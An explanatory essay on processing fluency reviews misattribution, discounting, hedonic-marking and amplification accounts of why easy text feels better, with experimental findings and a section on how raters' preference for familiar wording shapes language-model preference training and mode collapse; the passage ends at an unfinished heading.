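# Misattribution and discounting accounts of why processing ease feels like quality

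## What processing ease is and why it matters for rated text

Processing ease, which psychologists usually call processing fluency, is how easy it feels to perceive, read, understand or recall something. People tend to judge easy text better, truer and more likeable than harder text with the same content. Suppose someone asks a language model why bread dough should rest. One answer is "Resting gives the gluten time to relax, which makes the dough easier to shape." Another is "Left alone a while, gluten slackens, and dough that fought the hands will take a form." Both give the same reason and the same benefit. A rater (a person who scores or compares model outputs) reads both, picks the first and comments "better explanation." The first answer's wording is smoother and more familiar, and the rater has mistaken its ease of reading for a quality of the explanation.

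Whether that is a mistake depends on where the ease came from.

### Changing the ease and keeping the content

To show that ease itself affects a judgment, an experimenter has to change how easy something is to process and keep everything else the same. The simplest way is to change the print. Dark letters on a white page are easier to read than pale ones, and a clean font is easier than a cramped or ornate one. Repetition also works, because people process a statement more easily the second time they encounter it. So does priming, which means first showing people something that prepares them for what follows, such as briefly showing a matching outline just before a blurred picture.

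Another method varies how hard it is to recall examples. The experimenter asks some people for a few examples of their own assertive behaviour and others for many, then asks everyone how assertive they are. This changes the content as well as the difficulty, since people with the longer list have more evidence that they are assertive. Yet they rate themselves as *less* assertive, because the last examples were so hard to find. Since the content and the difficulty affect the ratings in opposite directions, the experimenter can tell that the difficulty had the larger effect.

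None of these methods quite matches the dough example. Changing the font leaves the words the same, but a smoother paraphrase changes them and may slightly change the meaning. Ease also has more effect when it varies between items than when it stays constant. A rater who compares two answers side by side sees that contrast on every trial, while a rater who scores a long run of answers in a single style mostly does not.

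All these methods change *objective* ease, the conditions that make processing fast and accurate. *Felt* ease is the ease a person would report, and the two can differ. *It Felt Fluent and I Liked it* (Forster, Ansorge and Leder, 2013) varied how long pictures stayed on the screen and subliminally primed some of them. People liked the objectively easier pictures more, but the differences in liking were larger when the researchers sorted the pictures by how easy people said the pictures felt.

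That result leaves open which way the influence runs, since people may call a picture easy because they like it. Forster, Fabi and Leder (2015), in *Do I really feel it?*, therefore manipulated the feeling of ease directly. They taped electrodes to the fingers of 55 participants and told them that the device measured how easily they processed each picture, though it recorded nothing. Participants saw noisy line drawings for between 100 and 400 milliseconds, each followed by either no curve or a fake skin-conductance curve that rose for high ease and fell for low. On a seven-point scale, they rated the drawings as easier after a rising curve than after a falling one (5.07 against 4.61) and liked them a little more (3.92 against 3.72). Longer viewing also raised both ratings, and the effects of viewing time and the curves did not interact.

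The effect is small, a fifth of a point, and it comes only from people who believed the feedback, because the researchers excluded the rest. The pattern held but was weaker in a second experiment, where a falling curve stood for high ease. Still, people's beliefs about their own ease seem able to shift how much they like a picture, even when the picture is no easier to see. The curve gave people feedback on how much ease they had felt but not on what had caused it, and most of the dispute is about the cause.

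### What caused the feeling, and what the judge makes of it

A tenant finds a lease hard to read. The cause might be *integral*, meaning that it belongs to the thing she is judging, such as sentences that run to ninety words each. Or it might be *incidental*, meaning that it has nothing to do with the lease, such as a dim lamp. Her explanation for the difficulty is an *attribution*, even if she never puts it into words. If the lamp caused the difficulty and she concludes that the landlord is hiding something, she has made a *misattribution*, assigning a feeling to the thing she is judging when something else caused it. If she notices the lamp and gives the difficulty less weight in judging the lease because the lamp explains it, she is *discounting*.

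If a reader finds a lease easy to read despite a dim lamp, she may decide that it must be very plainly written. This is *augmentation*, giving a feeling more weight because it arose despite a cause that should have prevented it. If she instead finds the lease hard to read and blames the lamp for more of the difficulty than it caused, she may trust the lease more than she would have in daylight. Psychologists call this *overcorrection*, adjusting a judgment by more than the feeling had changed it, which reverses the feeling's effect.

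Her conclusion also depends on her *lay theories*, her everyday beliefs about what makes thinking or reading easy or hard. If she believes that dim light is tiring, she blames the lamp, and if she believes that lawyers write obscurely when they have something to hide, she blames the landlord. Such beliefs are mostly right in general but can still be wrong about this particular evening. The task often determines which belief comes to mind. People asked whether they have seen a word before take ease as a sign of memory, while people asked how long the word stayed on the screen take the same ease as a sign of a longer display.

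The dough answers are harder to classify than the lease. If the first one reads easily because it puts cause before effect, the ease is integral and the rater is right to reward it. But she may also have read three hundred answers that week with the same turns of phrase. In that case some of the ease comes from her recent reading, and a reader who had spent the week on other prose would not feel it. One sentence can produce both kinds of ease at once, and she cannot tell from the feeling how much of each there is.

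### How a rater's choice trains a model

Companies that build language models collect choices like hers as *preference data*, records of which of two or more outputs raters chose. They use these records in post-training, which Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, describe as the sequence of steps that turns a raw pretrained model into an assistant. The raw or "base" model has learned only to predict the next piece of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Developers then use the preference data to fit a reward model, a second model that scores each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer raters will pick. Under the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, raters are equally likely to pick either of two answers with equal scores, and they pick an answer that scores 1 point higher about 73 percent of the time.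 The developers then adjust the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model on the ranked pairs.

Anything that regularly sways raters therefore ends up in the training signal, whether or not it has to do with quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argued that familiarity is one such thing. They called it *typicality bias*, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar, typical text over equally good unusual text. To measure how typical an answer is, they took the probability that a base model gives it, on the reasoning that a model trained on an enormous body of text finds ordinary text probable. They then wrote the reward as a sum:

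reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability of the answer under the base model) + noise

If the weight α is zero, raters care only about usefulness. If α is positive, they more often choose the more predictable of two equally useful answers.

Zhang and colleagues also derived how such a reward affects training. At the optimum, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to the base model's probability raised to the power γ, times a factor for usefulness, where γ = 1 + α/β and β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the base model. Any positive α puts γ above 1, which makes likely answers even likelier. If two jokes are equally good and the base model would tell the first 60 percent of the time, the trained model tells it about 69 percent of the time with γ at 2 and about 88 percent with γ at 5. In the end state, which researchers call mode collapse, the model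 keeps giving one answer where many would do. A better reward model does not solve this, since, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out, even a perfect estimate of what raters prefer can preserve their bias, and the problem persists as the preference data grow.

Zhang and colleagues found a positive α on HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for the correctness and the overall helpfulness of each answer. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. At these values, an answer's predicted chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the gap in typicality went from one standard deviation against it to one standard deviation in its favour.

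That is a large shift, but equally correct answers can differ in quality. A predictable answer may also be clearer or better organised, and if so, the raters were rewarding those qualities. Nobody asked the raters how easy they found the text, and the base model's probability is a proxy for a reader's experience. The estimate also uses the average probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't go straight into the formula for γ. In a wider check on four preference datasets and five base models, the chosen answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 made the choices in one of those datasets and another was a hybrid, so only two bear directly on human raters.

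How much of the sameness of model writing comes from raters is less certain than the derivation might suggest. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build their training data, attributes mode collapse to objectives that overemphasise a narrow set of preferred responses. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of open models through each stage of training and used an unrelated base model to measure how surprising their short stories were. The trained models' stories were 7 to 9 percent less surprising per token in one family and 24 to 25 percent in the other. Nearly all of that drop came with supervised fine-tuning, before the models had learned from any preference pairs. At the preference stage, the stories became very slightly *more* surprising by the base model's measure, while each family's own trained model continued to score them as more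 familiar. The study used small models and only ten story prompts, but the preference stage may do less to make text typical in general than to give a model a *house style*, the recurring wording, structure and tone by which a reader can tell one model's text from other text. Character names are an easy example. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes stories in which characters named Elara and Elias recur.

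### Would the preference survive an explanation?

Zhang and colleagues borrow from psychology the idea that people automatically perceive easy content as truer and better. Psychologists disagree about whether this is automatic. Suppose the rater with the dough answers learns that the first one felt so clear because she had been reading the same model's prose all week. Whether she would still prefer it depends on what the feeling of ease is.

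Processing ease may be a *nonspecific feeling*, one that has no content of its own and can inform many different judgments. Ease raises ratings of liking, but also of truth, familiarity, brightness and even loudness, which would be odd if it simply meant "good". On this view, best known from the feelings-as-information theory, the judge has to attribute the feeling to something before it can affect a judgment. A rater who learns that the ease has another cause should then lose some or all of her preference for the easier answer, and she may overcorrect and pick the other one.

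Alternatively, ease may be pleasant in itself, before any inference, a claim that psychologists call *hedonic marking*. *Make It Short and Easy*, a study of how username complexity affects trust, supports this claim by citing evidence that easy processing triggers facial muscle activity associated with positive experiences. In *Exploring the subjective feeling of fluency*, Forster, Leder and Ansorge asked whether fluency produces a positive feeling or an unspecific activation. They found that greater felt ease was associated with more positive ratings of the things people looked at, but was not associated with their ratings of arousal. If ease is pleasant in itself, a rater should still like an answer after learning exactly why it reads so nicely, whether or not her view of its accuracy changes.

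A third view is that ease is a cue whose meaning people learn. In everyday life, statements that are easy to process are often familiar, and familiar statements are often true, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. On this view, a rater who sees a few hundred smooth answers that turn out to be wrong, with feedback on each, should begin to mark smooth answers down, even if nobody tells her where the ease came from.

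## Ease as a vague feeling that the judge assigns to a cause

The attribution view began as a theory of memory. In a 1989 chapter, the psychologists Larry Jacoby, Colleen Kelley and Jane Dywan argued that the feeling of familiarity is a conclusion people reach too quickly to notice. This differs from the common assumption that a face feels familiar because it calls up a stored record of an earlier meeting. Repetition makes things easier to process, so ease is decent evidence of an earlier encounter, and people use it that way. But other things also make processing easy, and according to *Attributions of Fluency*, by Mantonakis, Bernstein and Loftus, people can't distinguish ease that comes from experience from ease that an experimenter has created.

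Jacoby and Kevin Whitehouse illustrated this with an old example. A man glances across a street before crossing, and then a shop window distracts him. When he crosses, he feels that he has crossed this street before. On their reading, the glance made the view easier to take in, but he has forgotten the glance, so he attributes the ease to an earlier visit.

Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, a history of Jacoby's work, describes how the two researchers recreated that glance in the laboratory. Participants studied a list of words, then judged whether each word in a test had been on the list. Another word appeared just before each test word, and on the critical trials it was the same word. When this preview lasted only 50 or 16 milliseconds, too short for people to notice, they more often "recognised" words they had never studied. When it lasted half a second, they became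 better at rejecting unstudied words. The preview should have made the test word easier to read in both cases, but people who saw it had an explanation for the ease and so gave it less weight as a sign of memory. They even overcorrected, saying they had studied the previewed words less often than words without a matching preview. According to *Conceptual fluency increases recollection*, the same reversal appears when experimenters tell participants about the previews.

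### Clear words seem old, and old words seem clear

If people infer familiarity from ease, the inference should also work in reverse, with memory producing false impressions of the present. Whittlesea, Jacoby and Girard (1990) tested both directions by showing people a list of words and then a test word behind a light or heavy mask of visual noise.

Some participants had to say whether the test word had been on the list. When a light mask made the word easier to read, they were more likely to say yes, even to words that had not been there. *Discovery Misattribution* describes this result as a drop in "old" responses when the experimenters degraded the words. When asked how clear the word looked, people judged words from the list to be clearer than new words behind the same masks. Ease of reading could therefore produce either a false memory or an illusion of clarity, depending on the question.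 Aßfalg and Bernstein (2012) conclude that people attribute ease to causes that seem salient in the context of the judgment, even when those causes did not produce the ease.

People can also attribute ease to something other than what produced it. In a 1988 study, Jacoby and colleagues played sentences against background noise, and listeners judged the same noise to be quieter when they had heard the sentence before. Benjamin et al. (1998), who regard their own account of memory judgments as compatible with Jacoby's, count such illusions of auditory clarity among the false inferences people draw when they mistake the source of an experience. In *Illusions of face memory*, Kleider and Goldinger (2003) turned from words to photographs of people and concluded that clarity makes faces seem more familiar.

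These findings are the best evidence that ease is a nonspecific feeling. But judgments of clarity, loudness and recognition have right answers, and each is obviously connected with ease. The connection is less obvious for quality and liking.

### From remembering to liking

The link to liking came from the *mere exposure effect*, Robert Zajonc's 1968 finding that people come to prefer things simply because they have encountered them more often. The effect doesn't require recognition. People develop preferences for images shown for 5 milliseconds, even though they can't pick them out afterwards. If repetition makes something easier to process and ease is a cue to memory, why would people like the images more without recognising them?

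Robert Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino proposed a two-step model in the early 1990s. Repeated exposure first makes an image easier to process, and the viewer then needs an explanation for the ease and takes whichever one is available. A viewer who doesn't know that she has seen the image before can't attribute the ease to repetition, so if the experimenter asks how much she likes the image, she attributes it to liking. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes the same model and adds that people who clearly recognise the images can attribute the ease to repetition, which should reduce how much they like them. Bornstein and D'Agostino tested this directly in 1994.

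*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Affective Judgments* points out that if ease links exposure to liking, as in the model, then ease from any other source should raise liking too. In that study, people did find pictures prettier after a matching prime or with stronger contrast. This supports the first half of the model, that ease matters, but it doesn't show that viewers misattributed anything, because people who simply enjoyed the ease would give the same ratings.

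Bornstein and D'Agostino had also found that exposure raises liking more when people barely see the images, which fits the attribution step well. Boredom could also explain this result, though. Mantonakis and colleagues note that people get bored after enough exposures and then give lower ratings of pleasantness. An image that someone consciously recognises may lose appeal because she can explain its ease, or because she is tired of looking at it.

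An experiment by Whittlesea and Price (2001) bears more closely on the second step. Participants saw pictures one, three or five times in a training phase. The researchers then asked some of them to choose the pictures they preferred and justify their choices, and this group did not favour the pictures they had seen more often. The researchers told others that they would have no cues for recognising particular pictures and should go by a general sense of familiarity. In this group, recognition rose with repetition. Mantonakis and colleagues conclude that people attribute the ease to whatever the task makes salient. But having to justify a choice also makes people look for details, which may stop them from feeling the ease at all and so leave them with no feeling to reassign.

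### Why people get the cause wrong

Norbert Schwarz came to the same problem from research on mood. In a 1983 study, he and Gerald Clore had interviewers telephone people on sunny and rainy days and ask how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported less satisfaction on rainy days, but not if the interviewer had first drawn their attention to the weather. Schwarz developed this finding into *feelings-as-information theory*, which holds that people use their feelings as evidence, like any other evidence. People notice what they feel much more readily than why they feel it, so they tend to take a feeling that occurs while they are thinking about something as a feeling about that thing.

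Processing ease is one of the feelings the theory covers. In *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, Schwarz (2018) explains the old intuition that beauty and truth go together by arguing that people judge both partly by how easy something feels to process. A mathematician who follows a proof easily may find it elegant or correct, depending on which question she is asking herself.

Bornstein and D'Agostino's two-step model and Schwarz's theory agree on most predictions. They differ in that the two-step model gives the viewer a feeling that needs explaining, whereas Schwarz's viewer usually attributes her ease to whatever is in front of her by default, without sensing that anything needs explaining. Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl (2013) defend a version of this default. They argue that people attribute feelings using quick assumptions backed by "sophisticated safety nets", and that this generally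 produces valid judgments because the thing a person is looking at usually is the source of her ease.

This difference matters when the other cause is obvious. If people actively look for an explanation, a rater who knows a model's house style well might conclude on her own that the answer feels easy because she has read so much in that style. If people credit the answer by default, she could recognise the style at once and still credit the answer, because nothing has led her to connect the style with the ease.

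### One experiment, step by step

Weisbuch and Mackie (2009), in *False fame, perceptual clarity, or persuasion?*, set up a situation in which people could attribute the same ease to two different things. Their 55 participants, all women studying introductory psychology, watched a series of faces on a screen for one second each. For some participants, the researchers hid four 23-millisecond flashes of another woman's photograph among the faces. This woman later appeared beside a 200-word essay, supposedly hers, that argued for higher taxes to repair freeways. The arguments were deliberately rather weak.

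1. *Ease registers.* The flashes have made the photograph easier to process, and the participant feels this as a slight smoothness.
2. *The real cause is out of reach.* She doesn't know about the flashes, so she can't credit them.
3. *The question supplies a cause.* Before the essay, the researchers asked some participants how "in focus" the photograph looked. The others waited a few seconds and went straight to the essay.
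4. *The judgment shifts.* Those who rated the photograph gave it 3.87 out of 7 if they had been exposed to the flashes and 3.12 if they had not. This is Whittlesea, Jacoby and Girard's clarity illusion again, with a face in place of a word. Those who went straight to the essay rated its arguments as stronger after the flashes (3.33 against 2.36).

Participants who had already rated the photograph showed no such gain for the essay. If anything, the flashes made the arguments seem slightly weaker (2.38 against 2.88). Weisbuch and Mackie had predicted this by postulating that only a judgment that plausibly explains the ease can benefit from it, and that once one judgment has benefited, others won't. On this account, participants who had already attributed the ease to the camera would not also attribute it to the essay.

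The first experiment's data are thin. Only 23 people went straight to the essay, and the gain in that group was not significant (p = .08). Neither was the drop in the other group (p = .29). The interaction was significant, meaning that the flashes affected the essay ratings differently in the two groups. Two further experiments, one of which used the woman's fame in place of the photograph's clarity, gave the same pattern, and this makes the result more believable.

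Weisbuch and Mackie expect clarity to be the strongest competing explanation for ease, because looking sharp is so close to being easy to see. Attractiveness is less closely related to ease, and exposure typically has small effects on it, with correlations of about .1 to .2. In their experiment, the flashes had no reliable effect on how attractive the woman seemed. In an earlier study of theirs, asking people whether they remembered the spokesperson did not change her persuasive advantage among those who had little or no awareness of having seen her, since having seen her before can explain the ease only to someone who believes it happened.

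### Only unexpected ease may count

In the late 1990s, Bruce Whittlesea and Lisa Williams proposed the *discrepancy-attribution hypothesis* to explain why ease doesn't always feel like familiarity. A close friend's face is probably the easiest to process, yet nobody is struck by how familiar a friend looks in the kitchen. A vaguely known face on a bus can seem strikingly familiar. According to the hypothesis, people constantly compare how well their processing is going with how well it should go. When the two match, nothing happens. When processing goes surprisingly well, people look for a reason, and if they attribute the ease to past experience, they feel familiarity.

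Their best-known evidence came from made-up words. People read an invented word such as "hension" more slowly than a real word, but much more easily than a jumble of letters. They also falsely recognised words like "hension" more often than real words or jumbles. People expect real words to be easy to read, but "hension" is easier than they expect a meaningless string to be.

The role of surprise explains why friends don't feel familiar, and why ease has more effect when it varies from item to item than when everything is equally easy. It also gives a second reason why knowing the cause of the ease removes the effect. According to Mantonakis and colleagues, people who know why something is easy perceive no discrepancy, so they have nothing to attribute. However, *The discrepancy-attribution hypothesis* (2001) reported that whether people perceive a discrepancy depends on the attitude they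 take toward their own processing, given the task. Someone reading for typing errors and someone reading for pleasure might not be surprised by the same sentence.

Other laboratories have found results that don't fit the hypothesis. Lee (2015), in *In Search of a Lost Effect*, placed easy words among hard ones, so that their ease should stand out, and compared them with easy words among other easy words. In two experiments on recognising words, people correctly recognised more of the words shown without a mask, and more of the rare words, but it made no difference whether a word stood out from its neighbours. A third experiment, on remembering to carry out an intention, found no effect of discrepancy either. Karpicke, McCabe and Roediger (2008) tested whether people feel the surprise that the hypothesis assumes. They used lists of related words that all point to a missing one, as "bed", "rest"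 and "dream" point to "sleep". People often claim to remember the missing word, which Whittlesea had explained by the surprising ease with which it comes to mind. But when asked about their experience of each word, people did not find the missing words surprising. They had expected to see those words even more than the ones from the list.

Outside recognition memory, the evidence is sparser and harder to interpret. In *Neurophysiological evidence that perceptions of fluency produce mere exposure effects*, Addante and Leynes showed people pictures of products. When every picture in a block was equally clear, people liked the products they had seen before better than new ones, but this pattern reversed when clarity varied at random from one picture to the next. This suggests the surrounding items matter for liking, though it isn't a direct measure of surprise. In a master's thesis, *Accounting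 for The Revelation Effect*, Currie (2018) studied the finding that solving a small puzzle just before seeing an item can make the item feel more familiar. If surprising ease is responsible, hard puzzles should increase this effect by making whatever follows seem easy by comparison. Recognition ratings fit this prediction, rising only after hard anagrams, but truth ratings rose only after easy ones. Currie still thinks the discrepancy account fits the results best.

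*Everything's Relative?* cites a study by Lanska, Olds and Westerman in which ease affected recognition about as much when each person saw only easy or only hard items as when each person saw both. People who saw only easy items must have compared them with an expectation they brought to the test. The paper cautions that liking may depend more on contrast with the other items people see.

### What the account predicts

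One formula can hold most of these claims together:

judgment = merit + w × (felt ease − expected ease − ease credited elsewhere)

*Merit* is the judgment the person would reach from the content alone, and w is how much ease counts toward the question she is answering. The last term is how much of the ease she attributes to something other than what she is judging. It depends on her beliefs, so it can be too high or too low. Suppose an answer deserves 4 points on its content, its felt ease is 5, she expected 3, and w is 0.5.

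| What the judge believes | Expected ease | Ease credited elsewhere | Judgment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular about the cause | 3 | 0 | 5.0 | Ease raises the judgment by a point |
| Another cause produced half of the surprising ease | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | Discounting |
| Another cause produced more than the 2 points of surprising ease | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | Overcorrection |
| Something made reading harder, and it was easy anyway | 3 | −1 | 5.5 | Augmentation |
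| An explanation that has no bearing on ease | 3 | 0 | 5.0 | No change |
| Nothing about the cause, but she expected this much ease | 5 | 0 | 4.0 | The advantage disappears without discounting |

An explanation unrelated to ease makes a useful control. Telling a rater that a machine wrote an answer may lower her rating because she distrusts machines, however easy the answer is to read. Discounting requires an explanation of the ease itself, which should lower ratings of easy answers more than ratings of hard ones. An equal drop across all answers has a cause other than discounting.

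People could easily mistake the effect predicted in the last row for discounting. A rater who has read hundreds of answers in one house style may come to expect that level of ease. Her preference for the style would then fade, although she has never thought about what makes the answers easy and couldn't say why her ratings have changed. Convincing her that the style didn't cause the ease should restore the preference if she was discounting, but should make no difference if she has simply come to expect the ease.

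How much the judge's preference for a familiar style weakens also depends on whether she expects ease from that style in particular or from the whole batch of answers. Suppose she compares an answer in the house style with an unusual one. If she has learned to expect ease from the house style, the familiar answer no longer gains anything from being easy. If she has one general expectation, set by the mixture of styles in the batch, the familiar answer is still easier than she expects and the unusual one is still harder. Whittlesea and Williams's "hension" result suggests the first possibility, since people seem to have different expectations for words and for strings of letters. But some studies have failed to find discrepancy effects in memory, so neither possibility is safe to rely on.

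### Why ease usually helps

The attribution account has no settled way to determine w in the formula. If ease has no content of its own, a person who is asked how *ugly* a picture is should rate easily processed pictures as uglier. George Mandler and colleagues found that exposure raised ratings of darkness as well as brightness, but on the whole, people judge easily processed things to be truer, prettier and better, and the account has to explain why.

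Supporters of this account often borrow from a rival to explain why attributions of ease are generally positive. Weisbuch and Mackie say it is because the experience of ease appears to be positive, which is the starting point of the hedonic marking view. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) describe a positive tone as the main way that ease affects evaluations, with inference and interpretation complicating the effect afterwards. The misattribution account can still hold if this is right. Schwarz also accepts that easy processing is usually pleasant, but he treats the pleasantness as another feeling whose source people can get wrong. On this view, a rater who found out why an answer felt so pleasant should still discount the feeling, much as people discounted the effect of the rain.

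The consumer researchers Lee and Labroo (2004) had a more basic objection. They argued that the findings that people misattribute ease came from judgments of qualities such as loudness and brightness, and that nobody had directly tested the same mechanism on liking. They also found that ease can lower liking when it comes from an association with something unpleasant. After thinking about lice, people find it easy to think of hair conditioner, but they don't like the conditioner any better. Lee and Labroo explain this without misattribution, saying that the unpleasant associations come to mind along with the product. Mantonakis and colleagues reply that such associations don't account for the whole pattern of results, though their own evidence comes from false memories of childhood foods, where ease is only indirectly involved.

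Lay theories can also determine whether ease counts for or against something. People may believe that good writing is easy to read and that true things sound familiar, and so count ease in favour when judging quality or truth. Unkelbach and Greifeneder propose roughly this, in a model that separates deciding what caused the ease from deciding what it means. Such beliefs could change, and in some settings they might be reversed. A reviewer who thinks that serious philosophy is difficult would take ease as a sign of shallowness, even if she correctly identified what caused it.

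## Ease as a feeling that is pleasant in itself

Norbert Schwarz helped develop both the theory that people mistake the source of their feelings and the main argument that ease feels good, which he made in a 2003 chapter with Piotr Winkielman, Tedra Fazendeiro and Rolf Reber. In their account of hedonic marking, ease first produces pleasure, which a person then treats as information about whatever she is judging, just as people treated their rainy-day mood as information about their lives.

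If ease is pleasant in itself, that would explain why it usually makes things seem better. This is hard to explain if ease starts out neutral, as in Bornstein and D'Agostino's two-step model. Someone looking for ugliness in a picture that is easy to process would have a pleasant feeling, and would be unlikely to attribute it to ugliness.

### Why ease might feel good

In *Mind at Ease Puts a Smile on the Face*, Winkielman and Cacioppo gave several reasons to expect ease to feel pleasant. Ease means that the small task of recognising something is going well, and pleasure at that progress would reward a person for finishing. Ease also suggests that she already has the knowledge she needs to deal with her situation. Easy things are often familiar, and familiar things are more likely to be harmless. People can sense that something is familiar before they can say what it is, so the reassurance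 could come very early. Clashing thoughts, by contrast, tend to feel bad, as in cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

These reasons make hedonic marking plausible, but a signal, such as a fuel gauge, can be useful without being enjoyable.

### Smiles too small to see

*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Affective Judgments* (Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz, 1998) reports that people rated circles with stronger contrast as both prettier and less ugly. They also liked patterns more and disliked them less when the patterns stayed on the screen longer. *The Fluency Amplification Model* (Albrecht and Carbon, 2014) compiles the sizes of these effects. A matching prime raised prettiness ratings of pictures by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, while contrast accounted for 75 percent of the variation in the circles' prettiness ratings on a white background and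 94 percent on a black one. Few people have opinions about how pretty a circle is, and Albrecht and Carbon suspect that participants guessed the purpose of the contrast.

The ugliness ratings could also fit a neutral feeling, because people may find "how ugly is this?" an unnatural question, answer "how pretty is this?" instead, and reverse the answer. Winkielman and Cacioppo designed their 2001 studies around this objection. They asked some people only about their positive reactions and others only about their negative ones, each on a scale that started at "no reaction". They also used electrodes on the skin of the face, which can detect muscle activity too slight to move it. Positive reactions activate the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth, and negative ones activate the muscle that knits the brow.

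In the first study, 16 students looked at 20 noisy line drawings of things like a horse or an airplane. An outline flashed for about 16 milliseconds before each drawing and matched it half the time. No student noticed the flashes. Among the eight students who rated their positive reactions, the cheek muscle was more active after matching outlines (p = .04), and ratings were also higher (2.46 versus 2.19 on a four-point scale). The eight who rated their negative reactions showed no difference in either muscle or in their ratings. On the neutral view, they should have reacted more negatively to the easy drawings.

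The second study dropped the outlines and varied how long each drawing stayed on the screen, from 300 to 900 milliseconds. The 22 students rated each drawing from "I don't like it at all" to "I like it a lot". Longer viewing increased cheek activity and ratings but didn't change brow activity. Since each drawing appeared only once, Winkielman and Cacioppo think that ease itself is pleasant, even without a sense of familiarity.

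In both studies the cheek muscle responded only in the first two seconds after the picture. The students didn't give a rating until 6 seconds after it in one study and 15 in the other, so they were probably not smiling because they were about to give a favorable rating.

The samples are tiny, and the ratings result in the first study depends on a one-tailed test; a two-tailed test would put it at about p = .06. A deeper problem is that the students who rated their negative reactions did not smile at the easy drawings, as they should have if the pleasure comes before any inference. Winkielman and Cacioppo suggest that the smile may appear only when people are monitoring their feelings and think those feelings matter for the task. A defender of the neutral view could reply that students who were looking for something to like attributed the ease to liking within two seconds and then smiled.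 The second study makes this less likely, because its students were watching for both positive and negative reactions, but they also knew that a question about liking was coming. Neither study recorded the faces of people who had nothing to evaluate.

### Felt ease and the pleasure

In Forster, Ansorge and Leder's 2013 experiments, liking followed felt ease more closely than it followed the objective conditions. If fast processing produced pleasure directly, liking should have followed those conditions closely. In later experiments by Forster and colleagues with fake skin-conductance curves, each participant's ratings of felt ease and liking also rose and fell together, with average correlations of .42 and .46.

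Some of that link could come from the method, because the same person gave both ratings within seconds of each other on similar seven-point scales. Still, the result fits poorly with one version of the two-step model, which predicts that people who reflect on their ease will discount it. Participants in these experiments thought about ease on every trial and still liked the easy pictures more. However, they had no reason to attribute the ease to anything except the picture, and people can notice a feeling without explaining it.

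### Brighter, darker, but not disliked

The best-known evidence that ease is neutral comes from a 1987 experiment by George Mandler, Yoshio Nakamura and Billie Van Zandt. Participants saw shapes that they could not later recognise, then chose between old shapes and new ones. They tended to choose the old shape when asked which they liked better or which was brighter, and other participants tended to choose it when asked which was darker. Since the old shapes can't have been both brighter and darker, the earlier exposure seems to have strengthened whichever judgment people were asked to make.

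Disliking was the exception, since people did not choose the old shapes as the ones they disliked more. Mandler and colleagues attributed this to the question, arguing that "disliking" often just means the absence of liking, so people judge which shape they like and then reverse the answer.

In 1998, John Seamon, Patricia McKenna and Neil Binder also found that repetition increased liking but not disliking. According to Albrecht and Carbon, however, Seamon's team could not reproduce the 1987 results for brightness and darkness. The 1998 study therefore replicated only the part of the 1987 pattern that hedonic marking predicts.

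One failed replication doesn't settle the dispute, and the neutral view has other support, such as the finding that familiar sentences make background noise seem quieter. The results for brightness and darkness are weaker evidence here than they may seem, because ease could be pleasant and still serve as a clue to brightness. Winkielman and Cacioppo accept that people draw further conclusions from ease. Good evidence that ease makes people judge something as *worse* would be a more serious problem for hedonic marking.

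### Ease as an amplifier

Albrecht and Carbon looked for such evidence. Two studies from the 1970s had found that repeated exposure made people like disliked paintings and unpleasant words even less. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman had argued that this happens because repetition also brings out a thing's meaning, and an unpleasant meaning can outweigh the small pleasure of ease. Albrecht and Carbon therefore varied how easy pictures were to process without repeating them. They flashed a matching or mismatching outline for 7 milliseconds before each of 60 photographs, which ranged from very repulsive to very attractive. Thirty-five people then rated how each photograph affected them, from 1 (very negative) to 6 (very positive).

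After a matching outline, people rated the most attractive photographs higher (5.08 against 4.99) and the mildly attractive ones higher too (4.46 against 4.38). They rated the most repulsive ones *lower* (1.60 against 1.68). Neutral photographs barely changed. Albrecht and Carbon concluded that ease has no pleasant or unpleasant tone of its own and simply amplifies the reaction that a thing already provokes. One way to write this is:

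judgment = neutral point + (merit − neutral point) × (1 + k × ease)

Here k is the strength of the amplification. With the neutral point at 3.5, the middle of the scale, the matching outlines moved these three groups of ratings 4 to 9 percent further from neutral.

Because the differences were less than a tenth of a point, the study needed a careful check that the outlines made the photographs easier to process, and its check was weak. Albrecht and Carbon ran the check on ten people, with outlines shown for 100 milliseconds instead of the 7 milliseconds used in the main experiment. They reported a two-tailed p of .044, but their test statistic (t = 1.74 with 59 degrees of freedom) gives a p of about .09.

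Albrecht and Carbon then repeated the experiment with the 100-millisecond outlines. The effect on repulsive photographs disappeared, and only the most attractive ones still gained (5.45 against 5.37). Since 28 of the 39 participants had seen the outlines, they suggest that people knew where the ease came from and stopped counting it. But the outlines were just as visible before the most attractive photographs, which kept nearly all of their gain.

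Amplification also does not easily explain the earlier results. Albrecht and Carbon note that line drawings of familiar objects may already be mildly pleasant, so amplifying that reaction would make ease look pleasant. But in Winkielman and Cacioppo's second study, the average rating for the shortest viewing time was 2.45, just on the disliking side of the scale's midpoint, and longer viewing still raised the rating.

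The idea would matter for text if it held up. If a rater reads a smoothly written answer that is plainly wrong, hedonic marking predicts that the smoothness will soften her verdict a little, while amplification predicts that it will make her verdict harsher.

### The camera advertisement

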